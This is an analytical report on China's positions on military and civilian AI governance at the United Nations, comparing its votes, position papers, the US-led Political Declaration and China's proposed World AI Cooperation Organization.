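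A government can agree with the principle and still abstain. The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records India's and Japan's explanations. India said that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might also improve nuclear command and that states should not stigmatize a whole technology. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Even Switzerland, which voted yes, thought the text did not adequately cover what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular.

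China also explained its vote, and it had already accepted the central idea elsewhere. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's abstention does not contradict that commitment, which covers only the final decision, whereas the Assembly's demand extends to the warning and communications systems that feed into it. Still, China made a commitment on nuclear AI directly to Washington a year before it declined to vote for a broader one at the UN. It would probably not have done so if it thought the subject belonged only in the UN.

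### Does the record match the words?

The Assembly's other disarmament votes show how China acts when it cares more about the outcome. In 2008, China and Russia submitted a draft treaty against weapons in space to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. In 2025, the Assembly voted 123 to 52 to urge an early start to work based on an updated version of that draft. China also openly opposed Japan's 2025 resolution on a road map to a world without nuclear weapons. It helped to force votes on the text and was one of five states that voted against it.

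China has neither sponsored the main resolutions on AI in weapons nor tried to stop them. In 2025, it did not sponsor the resolution on autonomous weapons or the one on military AI. Other governments requested the recorded votes that year. The United States, Iran and Russia requested them on autonomous weapons, the same three and Israel on military AI, and the United States, Britain, France and Russia on nuclear command.

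China's votes match its stated support for UN forums when the UN would only hold a discussion. They match it less well when a majority wants the discussion to lead to rules, because China then cites the need for consensus or better conditions. There is a reasonable argument for this position, since a treaty that the main military powers reject would restrain few of the weapons that worry people most. But China weakens its claim that the UN is the proper place to make rules if it abstains whenever members ask for them.

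### What China asked for in 2025 and 2026

China's fullest statement to the Assembly on military AI is a paper it submitted in April 2025 in response to Resolution 79/239, which asked for states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Thirty-one member states replied, compared with 73 that answered an earlier request for views on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues take the difference to mean that states have less developed positions on the broader subject, or less capacity to write about it.

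In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sets out five principles. Two, restraint by major countries and human control of weapons, repeat points from the paper China gave the CCW in 2021. China also wants military uses of AI to comply with the laws of war and reduce harm to civilians. It wants governments to assess risks early and limit proliferation without holding back peaceful uses. Under multilateralism, the ministry asks governments to support the UN "in fulfilling its due role" and to welcome other inclusive platforms.

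In the Assembly, China has come closest to addressing assurance in its suggestions for the next phase, where it proposes "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Under such a system, a program that schedules truck repairs might need only a basic check, while one that recommends targets would need trials in many kinds of terrain and weather.

The proposal is one clause long. China does not define the levels, say who would run the tests or suggest that anyone outside the country should see the results. It then asks each country to improve its laws and ethical guidelines according to national conditions, which suggests that each would test its own systems. Under international cooperation it lists dialogue, policy coordination and help with building capacity. China does not ask for engineers from different countries to compare test methods, but they could do so under the heading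 of dialogue, and nothing in the paper confines such an exchange to the UN.

The paper does not cover nuclear command, incident notices or crisis lines, although China does want states to avoid misunderstandings. Other governments were more specific. According to Bruun and colleagues' summary, the secretary-general's report of June 2025 lists 11 priorities drawn from the submissions, including transparency and confidence-building measures. Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged states to work out such measures region by region. He also wanted every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and called for a dedicated, inclusive process on military AI.

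The first step toward such a process was the informal exchange of June 15–17, 2026, in Geneva. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke on the opening day. According to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026), he called military AI an irreversible trend and asked governments to act prudently, respect humanitarian principles and consult multilaterally. He wanted the UN to play "an appropriate role" and all states to join in building a governance framework based on consensus.

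Shen also said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times. Taken literally, this would rule out a loitering munition that keeps operating after jamming cuts its radio link, although China's proposed ban in the CCW would permit such a weapon. The word "relevant" leaves room for exceptions, and Fudan's short account does not explain which systems Shen meant.

Shen was in effect asking for a framework with the Assembly's universal membership and the CCW's consensus rule. Such a framework would let China, Russia and the United States block decisions, which they cannot do in the Assembly.

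*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that experts explained how armies use AI to find targets and recommend courses of action. One example was the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used that year to help identify targets in Iran. Many speakers worried that faster decisions would leave people less time to think and could cause a conflict to escalate by accident.

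Possible remedies ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary pledges and exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. Participants did not agree on measures, though they largely agreed that more talks would be useful. South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that states use the following months to think about next steps for the Assembly in the fall.

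The United States did not attend. The listed options included an information exchange open to every state, which was the closest to what China and the United States would need. American diplomats had, however, taken part in the New York consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025. By mid-2026, China could insist on the UN as the place to discuss military AI as a whole without facing American questions there.

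### What China says in its UN speeches

Votes and formal papers are rare, but Chinese diplomats speak at the UN almost every day. *Framing AI at the UN* (Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło, 2026), a policy brief from the University of Lodz in Poland, analyzes 794 Chinese-language documents from the website of China's mission to the UN, containing speeches from 2024 and 2025. It uses a text-analysis program to sort passages into seven themes: development, society, security, governance, economy, AI, and a category for hegemony and the West.

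They then counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as another theme. If a diplomat said AI should help poorer countries modernize, for example, the passage counted as one link between AI and development.

AI accounted for 322 of 8,451 coded passages, or 3.8 percent. Of its 412 links to other themes, 165 were to development, 121 to governance, and only 54 to security. The security theme includes cybersecurity and data protection, so fewer than 54 links concern armed forces. Even if each of the 54 links came from a different speech, only about one speech in fifteen would connect AI with security.

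Links between AI and hegemony or the West were even rarer, at seven, or eight with references to the United States included. Chinese diplomats do attack American policy on AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in December 2024 that China opposed both "small circles" aimed at particular countries and rules that a few states impose on the rest. But such attacks are a small part of what Chinese diplomats say about AI, which they mostly present as a means of development.

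Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China is deliberately vague. It rarely defines terms such as "people-centered" and "fairness", so they attract wide support without committing it to anything specific. The researchers also find that the speeches omit domestic surveillance and data control, cross-border data flows, the power of private companies, intellectual property, and any means of enforcing the norms that China promotes. The lack of enforcement bears most directly on military AI.

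The counts support the claim that China talks about AI mainly in terms of development, but they are weaker evidence for the claim about intent. The researchers did not compare China's speeches with another country's, and delegates from most countries use phrases at the UN that nobody could object to. A similar count of American or Brazilian speeches might find just as much vagueness. The brief also gives two totals for the theme of hegemony and the West, 196 passages in one place and 232 in another, though neither would change the overall pattern.

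China has described the UN's role in more modest terms for military AI than for AI in general. In September 2024, at a meeting on helping countries to build AI capacity, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the world had one system and one set of rules, with the UN at its core, and that states must establish a mechanism within the UN for governing AI. In the April 2025 paper on military AI, China asked only that the UN fulfill its "due role", and Shen spoke in 2026 of an "appropriate" role. These are stock phrases, so the difference may mean little. But it fits the voting record, in which China is more willing to have the UN host a discussion of military AI than to let its members decide the outcome.

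### The two civilian resolutions of 2024

China and the United States worked together more closely in the Assembly in 2024 than they have since. The American resolution, on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, came first. *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the American policy research group CAIDP, dates the draft to March 11. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on March 21, with more than 120 co-sponsors, including China.

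On July 1 the Assembly adopted China's resolution on international cooperation in building AI capacity, also without a vote. Capacity means the training, equipment and expertise a country needs to use AI. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States. China and the United States both limited their resolutions to AI in the non-military domain.

China and the United States thus each endorsed the other's priority. The American text, which China co-sponsored, encouraged governments and developers to test AI systems for weaknesses before putting them into use. The Chinese text promoted an open, fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that fits China's complaints about American limits on the sale of advanced chips. The United States co-sponsored that text but kept the limits, and China's endorsement of testing did not require it to share any results.

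The two resolutions involved real cooperation between China and the United States, because their diplomats had to negotiate wording that both could accept, and either country could have forced a vote or declined to co-sponsor. This cooperation also led to a workshop on AI capacity in Shanghai, which China and the UN Secretariat held within two months of the July resolution for representatives of nearly 40 countries. But the workshop was for countries that wanted to learn about AI, and neither resolution gave Chinese and American specialists a reason to meet.

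Leaving out armed forces made agreement easier, but it was not always necessary. In December 2024, China and the United States also voted for resolution 79/239 on military AI, which asked governments only for their views and so required about as little of them as the civilian texts did. In 2024, the two rivals could therefore agree in the UN on any of three subjects, as long as the text was general and let each of them decide what to do about it.

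The UN has since kept civilian and military AI apart. In August 2025 the Assembly set the terms, without a vote, for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it, both limited to non-military uses. This division is awkward for testing, because an army may use the same kind of image-recognition software as a hospital or a port, and the panel's findings on how such software fails would matter to military and civilian users. The United States voted no when the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 (AP, 2026).

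## The US-led Political Declaration that China did not join

American diplomats deliberately left military uses out of their 2024 resolution on civilian AI. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) reports that a senior US official told reporters there were "ample places" to discuss military AI, including in the UN. The US had created its own place to discuss it a year earlier, when it published the Political Declaration.

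### How the Declaration came about

The State Department released the declaration on February 16, 2023, in The Hague, during the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary for arms control, invited "all states" to join, according to Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023), so the invitation extended to China. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) traces the motivation for the declaration to the CCW's expert meetings on autonomous weapons at the UN.

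Few governments accepted the declaration at first. One obstacle was a provision, described in DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, meant to keep AI out of the use of nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, some states thought the provision legitimized nuclear weapons and were reluctant to endorse it. The United States dropped the provision and issued a revised version of the declaration in November 2023.

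The revision succeeded in attracting endorsements. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported that Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsing states on November 1 and that there were 47 by the middle of that month. SIPRI counted 58 at the end of 2024, a little under a third of the UN's members.

Membership in the declaration only partly follows countries' ties to the United States. Most of Washington's closest partners joined, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Neutral Austria, the main sponsor of the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, also joined, as did Libya and the Dominican Republic, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). In March 2024, The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* listed Brazil, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia, along with China, as important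 countries that had not joined.

### What an endorser takes on

A government joins the Declaration by endorsing it and does not have to ratify it. It promises to apply ten measures to its own military AI, to make that commitment public and to release "appropriate information" on how it is doing so. It also agrees to keep talking with the other endorsers and to promote the measures elsewhere. The Declaration does not provide for inspectors or set deadlines.

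Steene and Jenks (2023) go through the Declaration's measures one at a time in their commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped develop the Declaration, so the commentary is a good guide to what the American drafters meant. The measures cover all military AI, including payroll software and programs that help choose officers for promotion.

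Suppose an army that had endorsed the Declaration wanted the loitering munition described earlier. Lawyers would check that the army could use it within the laws of war. Senior officials would oversee its development and deployment. (Pentagon policy requires a senior review before formal development of most autonomous weapons and another before fielding.) The developers would have to define what the munition is for, such as attacking armor in open country, and test it rigorously for that use. Testing would continue throughout its service, and if its software kept learning, the army would have to watch for any loss of critical safety features. Operators and the commanders who approve its use would need to know when it is likely to fail. The munition would also need safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate it.

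The word "appropriate" qualifies several of these duties. Steene and Jenks explain that tests and safeguards should be more rigorous where a failure could do more harm, which is sensible, but each government judges for itself how much rigor is needed. Under the auditing measure, an endorser's own defense personnel must be able to examine a system's data, design and documentation. Steene and Jenks make clear that the measure gives no one outside the endorser's defense establishment a right to do so. A state could therefore carry out all ten measures without showing a rival any test results.

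### The working groups and the halt in 2025

The more interesting part of the Declaration, for anyone hoping for a safety exchange, was the work that followed. In March 2024, more than 150 representatives of 60 countries met outside Washington for two days. Forty-six of those governments had endorsed the text and 14 came as observers. They set up three working groups:

- Assurance, under the United States and Bahrain, took the measures on defined uses, testing and safeguards.
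- Accountability, under Canada and Portugal, took training, documentation and the care that personnel exercise.
- Oversight, under Austria, took legal reviews, supervision by senior officials and unintended bias.

The meeting drew heavily on Pentagon practice. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of the Pentagon's online Responsible AI Toolkit, walked delegates through it and answered questions. Johnson said afterwards that the task was to turn high-level principles into tests and metrics that a military can use to show it follows them. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told Breaking Defense that the process let governments discuss their actual difficulties with one another. These discussions were private, without the activists and companies that attend REAIM summits.

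The Declaration's working group on assurance had the job of working out how militaries should test AI, and no UN forum had a similar group. The Declaration's working groups covered a narrower subject than the UN's informal exchanges of June 2026, and had a year to work on it before the next plenary.

States that endorsed the Political Declaration presented their work at a UN side event in October 2024, but the process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. It reports no formal US withdrawal, so the endorsements presumably still stand, but nobody is convening the states that made them.

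The Trump administration's later documents make a revival of the Declaration unlikely. In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, called for "hard-nosed realism" instead of "utopian idealism" and accepted no limits on its use of AI except legal ones ("any lawful use"). Just Security found that the strategy mentioned responsible AI only in a subtitle.

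The Pentagon had started another, smaller coalition in September 2020, the AI Partnership for Defense, in which defense officials from 13 countries compared how they were adopting AI and applying ethical principles to it. Its founders included Israel, Japan, South Korea and several European states. The Partnership was open only to invited countries, whereas any government could endorse the Declaration.

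### What Chinese officials have said

No Chinese official appears to have publicly explained why China stayed out of the Declaration. In its April 2025 submission to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs recalled China's 2021 and 2023 proposals but did not mention the Declaration, which by then had 58 endorsers. The ministry's preference can only be inferred from its call for governance frameworks based on "broad participation and extensive consensus".

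According to Bruun and colleagues, the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI records a related objection that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, risk fragmentation and could undermine more inclusive efforts. They do not say which governments hold this view. The objection is close to what China says about rules made by a few states, and Russia gave fragmentation as a reason for voting against the 2024 resolution on military AI.

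China also declined to endorse the outcome texts of the REAIM summits in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. According to Just Security, China's main objection to the Seoul text was its wording on human involvement in nuclear decisions. The United States endorsed the Seoul text but declined the A Coruña one.

Officials did not explain those refusals either. After Seoul, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's principles and said other parties had recognized them well, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). In A Coruña, Chinese delegation head Li Chijiang told countries to abandon "the obsession with absolute military advantage" and to support the UN.

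The most detailed published argument comes from Jin Liang, a journalist at Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes Jin's article on the A Coruña text. Jin argued that terms such as "responsible use" are vague, that the framework could entrench Western dominance of the technology, and that China is catching up and needs room to develop its own systems. Jin also accused Washington of preferring "small-circle" rules among allies.

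The complaint about vagueness is hard to take seriously, because China asked countries in its own 2021 paper to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The other two points are about who gains from the rules and could apply to the Declaration as easily as to the Spanish text, although Jin does not speak for the government.

### The Declaration and China's 2021 paper compared

If Chinese officials objected to what the Declaration requires, comparing it with the position paper China submitted to the CCW fourteen months earlier should reveal the objection. The table covers the ten measures in order.

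| Measure | Political Declaration, 2023 | China's position paper, 2021 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Armed forces adopt and implement the principles | Governments strengthen regulation of military AI | Partial |
| B | Legal reviews or other steps to keep use within the law; AI used to protect civilians better | New weapons and methods of warfare comply with the law; fewer collateral casualties | Close |
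| C | Senior officials oversee systems whose failure or misuse would have grave consequences | "Tiered and categorized regulation", with no mention of who decides | Partial |
| D | Steps to minimize unintended bias | Nothing | None |
| E | Relevant personnel exercise appropriate care | Countries act prudently and responsibly | Close |
| F | A state's own defense personnel can audit methods, data and documentation | An accountability mechanism, with no mention of documentation | Partial |
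| G | Training for those who use AI or approve its use, so that they know its limits | "Necessary training for operators" | Close |
| H | Explicit, well-defined uses | Nothing | None |
| I | Rigorous testing and assurance throughout a system's life; monitoring of systems that keep learning | More secure, reliable and manageable technology; better capacity to assess it | Partial |
| J | Safeguards such as detecting unintended behavior and deactivating the system | Human control of weapons; efforts to let people suspend them at any time | Close |

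Of the Declaration's ten measures, four have a close counterpart in the Chinese paper, four have a partial one, and two have none. The paper contradicts none of the ten, so China could have endorsed the Declaration in 2023 without retracting anything it had told the CCW.

Where China's positions partly match the Declaration, China usually states the goal and the Declaration adds the procedure by specifying who reviews a system, what they look at, and when. For example, China wanted AI to be reliable but did not ask anyone to test it, a gap that the ministry's 2025 proposal on testing has since narrowed. The American drafters had more procedure to draw on because the Pentagon had published its own rules and principles. Measure D, on bias, comes almost word for word from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

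The Chinese paper is stricter on human control, because none of the Declaration's ten measures requires a person to control a weapon. The Declaration's introduction says only that armed forces should use AI in operations within a responsible human chain of command, which a commander could satisfy by ordering the launch. Even the safeguards in Measure J can be automatic. Steene and Jenks give the example of space rockets that monitor themselves and self-destruct if they malfunction, because software reacts faster than a person can. Similarly, a loitering munition that steers itself into an empty field after losing its radio link would have a safeguard under the Declaration, but it would not meet the standard in China's paper, which calls for people to be able to suspend a weapon.

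This difference would not have kept China out, since a government can endorse a looser text and still hold itself to a stricter one. But it is evidence against the idea that China stayed out because the Declaration's requirements for weapons were too strict.

The Chinese passages with no counterpart in the Declaration are mostly about power. Besides the clauses on military advantage, technology barriers, data and help for developing countries, China asks countries never to use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, to restrain their own research and to curb proliferation. The Declaration is about how carefully a military builds and operates its systems, whatever their purpose.

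### Content, authorship or membership

That last contrast is the best argument that content did matter. An army could follow all ten measures and still use military AI to dominate its neighbors. To Beijing, a text that certifies the leading military power as "responsible" while leaving its lead untouched might look worse than no text. American officials would have found it very hard to accept China's language on advantage and trade barriers, especially after imposing broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022.

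But these passages better explain why the United States would not endorse China's paper than why China would not endorse the Declaration. China has accepted texts on precautions alone. In the CCW's September 2026 elements, it did not block precautions against bias and automation bias, which the Declaration covers in measures D and G, or a responsible human chain of command, a phrase that also appears in the Declaration's introduction. The comparison is imperfect because the elements cover only autonomous weapons and came three years later, but it makes it unlikely that the measures themselves kept China from endorsing the Declaration.

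Nuclear wording does not explain China's absence either, at least after November 2023. By then the United States had removed the provision on nuclear weapons, the kind of language China reportedly objected to in Seoul, but China still did not join.

Disclosure may better explain why China did not join. In an April 2024 interview, *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (Kimball and Giacomo 2024), Stewart said that the United States and China disagreed over basic concepts and that Washington regarded transparency as stabilizing. Stewart was talking about nuclear weapons, but the Chinese military is no more open about AI. The Declaration's text requires little disclosure, because each endorser decides what information is "appropriate" to release. The working groups would have been more uncomfortable for China, because officers from 50 countries, many of them American allies, could have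 asked a Chinese delegate how the People's Liberation Army tests a target-recognition program and would have noticed a refusal to answer.

American authorship alone does not seem to keep China from supporting a text. In the same week of March 2024 that the Declaration's endorsers met outside Washington, the General Assembly adopted the American resolution on civilian AI, which China co-sponsored. China has also endorsed a text from outside the UN, the Call to Action from the 2023 summit in The Hague where Washington launched the Declaration, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The United States also endorsed the Call to Action.

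The Declaration stood apart because Washington both drafted it and convened the group that would develop it. Endorsers may refine the measures or add new ones, so China would have had some say over later versions, and the 2023 revision showed that the drafters were willing to concede a point that was losing them support. But the text does not specify how endorsers make decisions. China would have lacked the veto it has in the CCW and would have been one of about sixty endorsers, in meetings that the United States called and for which it supplied most of the material.

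The coalition's membership therefore explains China's absence better than the declaration's content does, though the evidence is thin. The A Coruña text doesn't fit this explanation well. The United States neither led nor endorsed it, and it omitted the nuclear language in the Seoul text, yet China still declined to endorse it. China may have grown warier of any text from outside the UN, or it may have seen no reason to accept limits that the United States had just refused.

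China's participation would also have been a problem for the US and its allies. Jenkins invited every state, but the assurance group was useful because officials could talk frankly about how their systems fail. The Pentagon and its allies would probably have discussed fewer of those failures with Chinese officers present.

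## The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and the 2025 action plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's own principles for AI, in October 2023, between the first version of the Declaration and the revised one. The Initiative and the action plan that China released in July 2025 contain its broadest statements about the UN's role in AI. The Initiative has only one sentence about armed forces, and the plan has none.

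### How the Initiative reached the UN

Xi presented the Initiative on October 18, 2023, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a meeting for countries in China's overseas infrastructure program, most of them developing. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, Huang points out that this was only two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit, and that in August Xi had proposed an AI study group for the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). China and the United States both joined the declaration at the British summit, which, like the Belt and Road and BRICS meetings, was not a UN event.

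In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023), Ambassador Zhang Jun asked the secretary-general to circulate the text of the Initiative to the General Assembly. The UN did so on October 30 as document A/78/565. The document number can make the Initiative look weightier than it is, because any member state can have a paper circulated this way without a vote, and the paper remains a statement by the government that sent it.

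Zhang filed the Initiative under five items of the Assembly's agenda. Three concern technology for development, globalization and cybercrime. The other two, on information technology in international security and the treaty that bans biological weapons, are closer to military matters. None is about autonomous weapons, although the First Committee was to vote on its first resolution about them two days later. Zhang did not explain the selection, but it suggests that Chinese diplomats did not see the Initiative as a contribution to the debate on autonomous weapons.

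### The clauses that matter for armed forces

The full English text of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) has eleven unnumbered points. The sentence on military AI ends the third point, after a passage on terrorists and criminals. It calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" when they research, develop and use AI in the military field.

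This sentence covers much less than the advice on military AI that China gave the CCW two years earlier, which had eight headings. It does not mention weapons, training or responsibility for mistakes, and an army could satisfy it just by stating that it acts prudently.

The fifth point is more useful, though China did not write it specifically for armies. In it, China proposes to test AI according to its risk, and asks research and development organizations to keep AI under human control and make it reviewable and traceable. These organizations include companies that write target-recognition software, and the point does not exempt their military customers.

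In the fourth point China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". This objection covers only exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development. It fits the controls on chipmaking equipment that the United States coordinated with Japan and the Netherlands, but it fits the Political Declaration poorly, since any state could endorse the Declaration and none of its ten measures restricts anyone's access to technology. Huang likewise takes Zhang's July 2023 complaint to the Security Council about "exclusive small clubs" to refer to American chip controls. The clause is therefore weak evidence for why China stayed out of the Declaration.

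The UN appears only in the last point, where China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution" for governing AI. On a strict reading, China commits itself only to supporting discussions in the UN and does not say that the institution must belong to the UN. The proposed remit covers AI development, security and governance, which is broad enough to include military AI if states wanted it to. Two points earlier, China asks for wide participation and decisions by consensus, the rule that protects it in the CCW.

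Huang sees some room for cooperation in the language on risk, because it resembles American, British and European proposals for testing. The English version uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements used "safety". Both words translate *ānquán*, so a Chinese official who proposes an exchange on *ānquán* might mean faulty software, hostile hackers or both. The two sides would have to settle which before agreeing on an agenda.

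Broad statements have not always constrained China in practice. Huang recalls that in 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration against mass surveillance that would have ruled out China's own use of AI. The Initiative is even less demanding because it has no deadlines and no way to verify compliance.

### The action plan of July 2025

China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on July 26, 2025, at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan opens with six principles, followed by thirteen actions. The principles are that AI should serve humanity, respect national sovereignty, fit development goals, be safe and controllable, be fair and inclusive, and rest on open cooperation.

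| Part of the plan | Subject | UN body or process named |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Aims and principles | Pact for the Future; Global Digital Compact |
| Action 1 | Opportunities of AI | 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development |
| Action 2 | Innovation | None |
| Action 3 | Use in industry and services | None |
| Action 4 | Digital infrastructure | None |
| Action 5 | Open-source software and exchanges | None |
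| Action 6 | Data | None |
| Action 7 | Energy and environment | None |
| Action 8 | Technical standards | International Telecommunication Union |
| Action 9 | Use by public services | None |
| Action 10 | AI safety | None |
| Action 11 | Carrying out the Global Digital Compact | The Pact and the Compact; the UN as "main channel"; the scientific panel on AI; the global dialogue on AI governance |
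| Action 12 | Capacity building | None |
| Action 13 | Governance with companies and researchers | None |

The Pact for the Future is a declaration that UN members adopted in September 2024, and the Global Digital Compact is its annex on digital technology. The International Telecommunication Union is a UN agency, but the two other standards bodies that China names in Action 8, ISO and IEC, are not part of the UN.

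Action 11 of the 2025 plan contains the strongest statement about the UN. In it, China wants countries to use the UN as the main channel, though not necessarily the only one, for closing the digital divide and building a fair system of digital governance. The two new bodies that China supports in Action 11, the scientific panel and the global dialogue, deal only with civilian AI.

Action 10 is the part closest to a safety exchange, and China does not tie it to the UN. China wants countries to build a system for testing AI risks, share information about threats, prepare emergency responses and set up "open platforms to share best practices". Two governments could begin most of this by themselves. The word "open" suggests a wider membership, but China does not say who should run the platforms.

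Action 12 goes further by listing "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" among the ways to help developing countries. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results. A hospital in Kenya, for example, could buy a program for reading X-rays without repeating the trials that a Chinese laboratory had run. The two countries would first have to agree on which X-rays to use, how many errors to tolerate and who may run the tests. Defense engineers comparing target-recognition software would have to agree on similar things. But the plan is about helping poorer countries use civilian AI, and China does not propose opening its military laboratories.

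The action plan never mentions armed forces, weapons or military AI. Its "main channel" sentence is about digital development, so citing it as Chinese military policy overstates China's commitment to UN rules for armies. China's April 2025 paper on military AI is the better source, and it gives the UN a more modest role.

The omission does not show that China wants armies to escape regulation either, because the ministry had just dealt with the subject separately. China also called on countries to deliver on the Pact for the Future, which contains promises to continue talks about lethal autonomous weapons and to keep assessing the risks of military AI. This call indirectly repeated those promises, but they are only promises to keep talking, which China had already supported in the Assembly.

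### From civilian texts to military forums

Chinese officials group civilian and military AI texts together, as if they all belonged to one policy. The Foreign Ministry's arms control department lists seven documents from 2022 to 2025 on its web page *Artificial Intelligence Issues*. Only the April 2025 paper is about military AI. The others include the Initiative, the action plan, and papers on ethics and on training for developing countries.

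The ministry took its April 2025 proposal for testing military AI word for word from the 2023 Initiative, so the proposal is less impressive as a contribution on assurance. If the ministry had developed it with the armed forces, it would probably include something that applies only to them, such as trials under jamming or against decoys.

The Initiative also uses wording similar to China's earlier proposals on military AI. In 2021, China asked the CCW for "tiered and categorized regulation" of military AI, and the 2023 Initiative includes "tiered and category-based management" for AI in general. Shen Jian's June 2026 request for a governance framework based on consensus closely follows the Initiative.

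Reusing these phrases has advantages for a diplomat. Other governments have heard them before, Xi has endorsed some of them, and no ministry in Beijing needs to approve a new position. But the phrases are no more exact when officials use them in a forum on weapons. The Initiative does not, for example, specify the risk level of a loitering munition.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On the day China released the action plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organization for AI, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). The action plan does not mention the proposal. A year later, the organization had a treaty, a name (the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO) and a planned headquarters in Shanghai. WAICO is the best test of whether China's policy centers on the UN, because China was designing it and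 could choose whether to place it within the UN.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Eight more signed on July 30 and 31 (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026), and by November there were 38 signatories. On November 9, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to ratify the agreement and was still working to get the organization running (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The agreement then still needed two of the three ratifications required for it to take effect.

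*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's 37 members as of August: 16 in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Pakistan and South Africa had signed. The United States, India, Japan and Britain had not, nor had any member of the European Union. By ordinary population figures, the members have closer to 40 percent of the world's population than the nearly half given in a Chinese estimate that SESEC repeats, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' total.

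China's organization has fewer members than the coalition behind the Political Declaration had, but they accept more obligations, since its treaty commits them to pay dues and endorsing the declaration did not. In both cases, a great power designed the group and invited every state, but its main rival did not join. A commentary in Ludovika, a Hungarian university's publication, attributes the American absence from China's organization to Washington's opposition to regulating AI, and the European absence to the EU having its own AI law.

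Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, gives the most detailed account of the agreement. Magliveras (2026) points out that Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI. Its members would have to amend the treaty before using it to write rules for autonomous weapons or to compare military tests. Any competition with the UN would therefore be over civilian AI, and military AI would stay with the CCW and the First Committee.

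Article 7 is more surprising because it lets the organization's council decide by vote, while in the CCW China has defended consensus as a matter of principle. The council, in which every member has a seat, tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. Two-thirds of the membership must attend, so with 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could then be enough, with or without China's. China seems willing to accept voting in an organization that it founded and hosts, and where the United States has no seat. That supports the suspicion that it values consensus in the CCW mainly for the protection it gives.

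### Does the organization support the UN or compete with it?

Any state may join China's organization with its council's approval, but it is not UN-centered, because it is not part of the UN. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an "independent intergovernmental international organization", with its own secretariat and budget.

People who think the organization supports the UN can point to its agreement, which commits members to following the purposes of the UN Charter and makes promoting "convergence" with the UN's work on AI one of the organization's functions. SESEC lists helping the UN play a better role as one of three priorities, along with training for developing countries and matching those who need AI with those who can supply it. Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural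 development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). They can also argue that the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue can study and discuss AI, but neither was set up to train engineers in Zambia or find them computing power. An organization that did so would help more states take part in the UN's debates.

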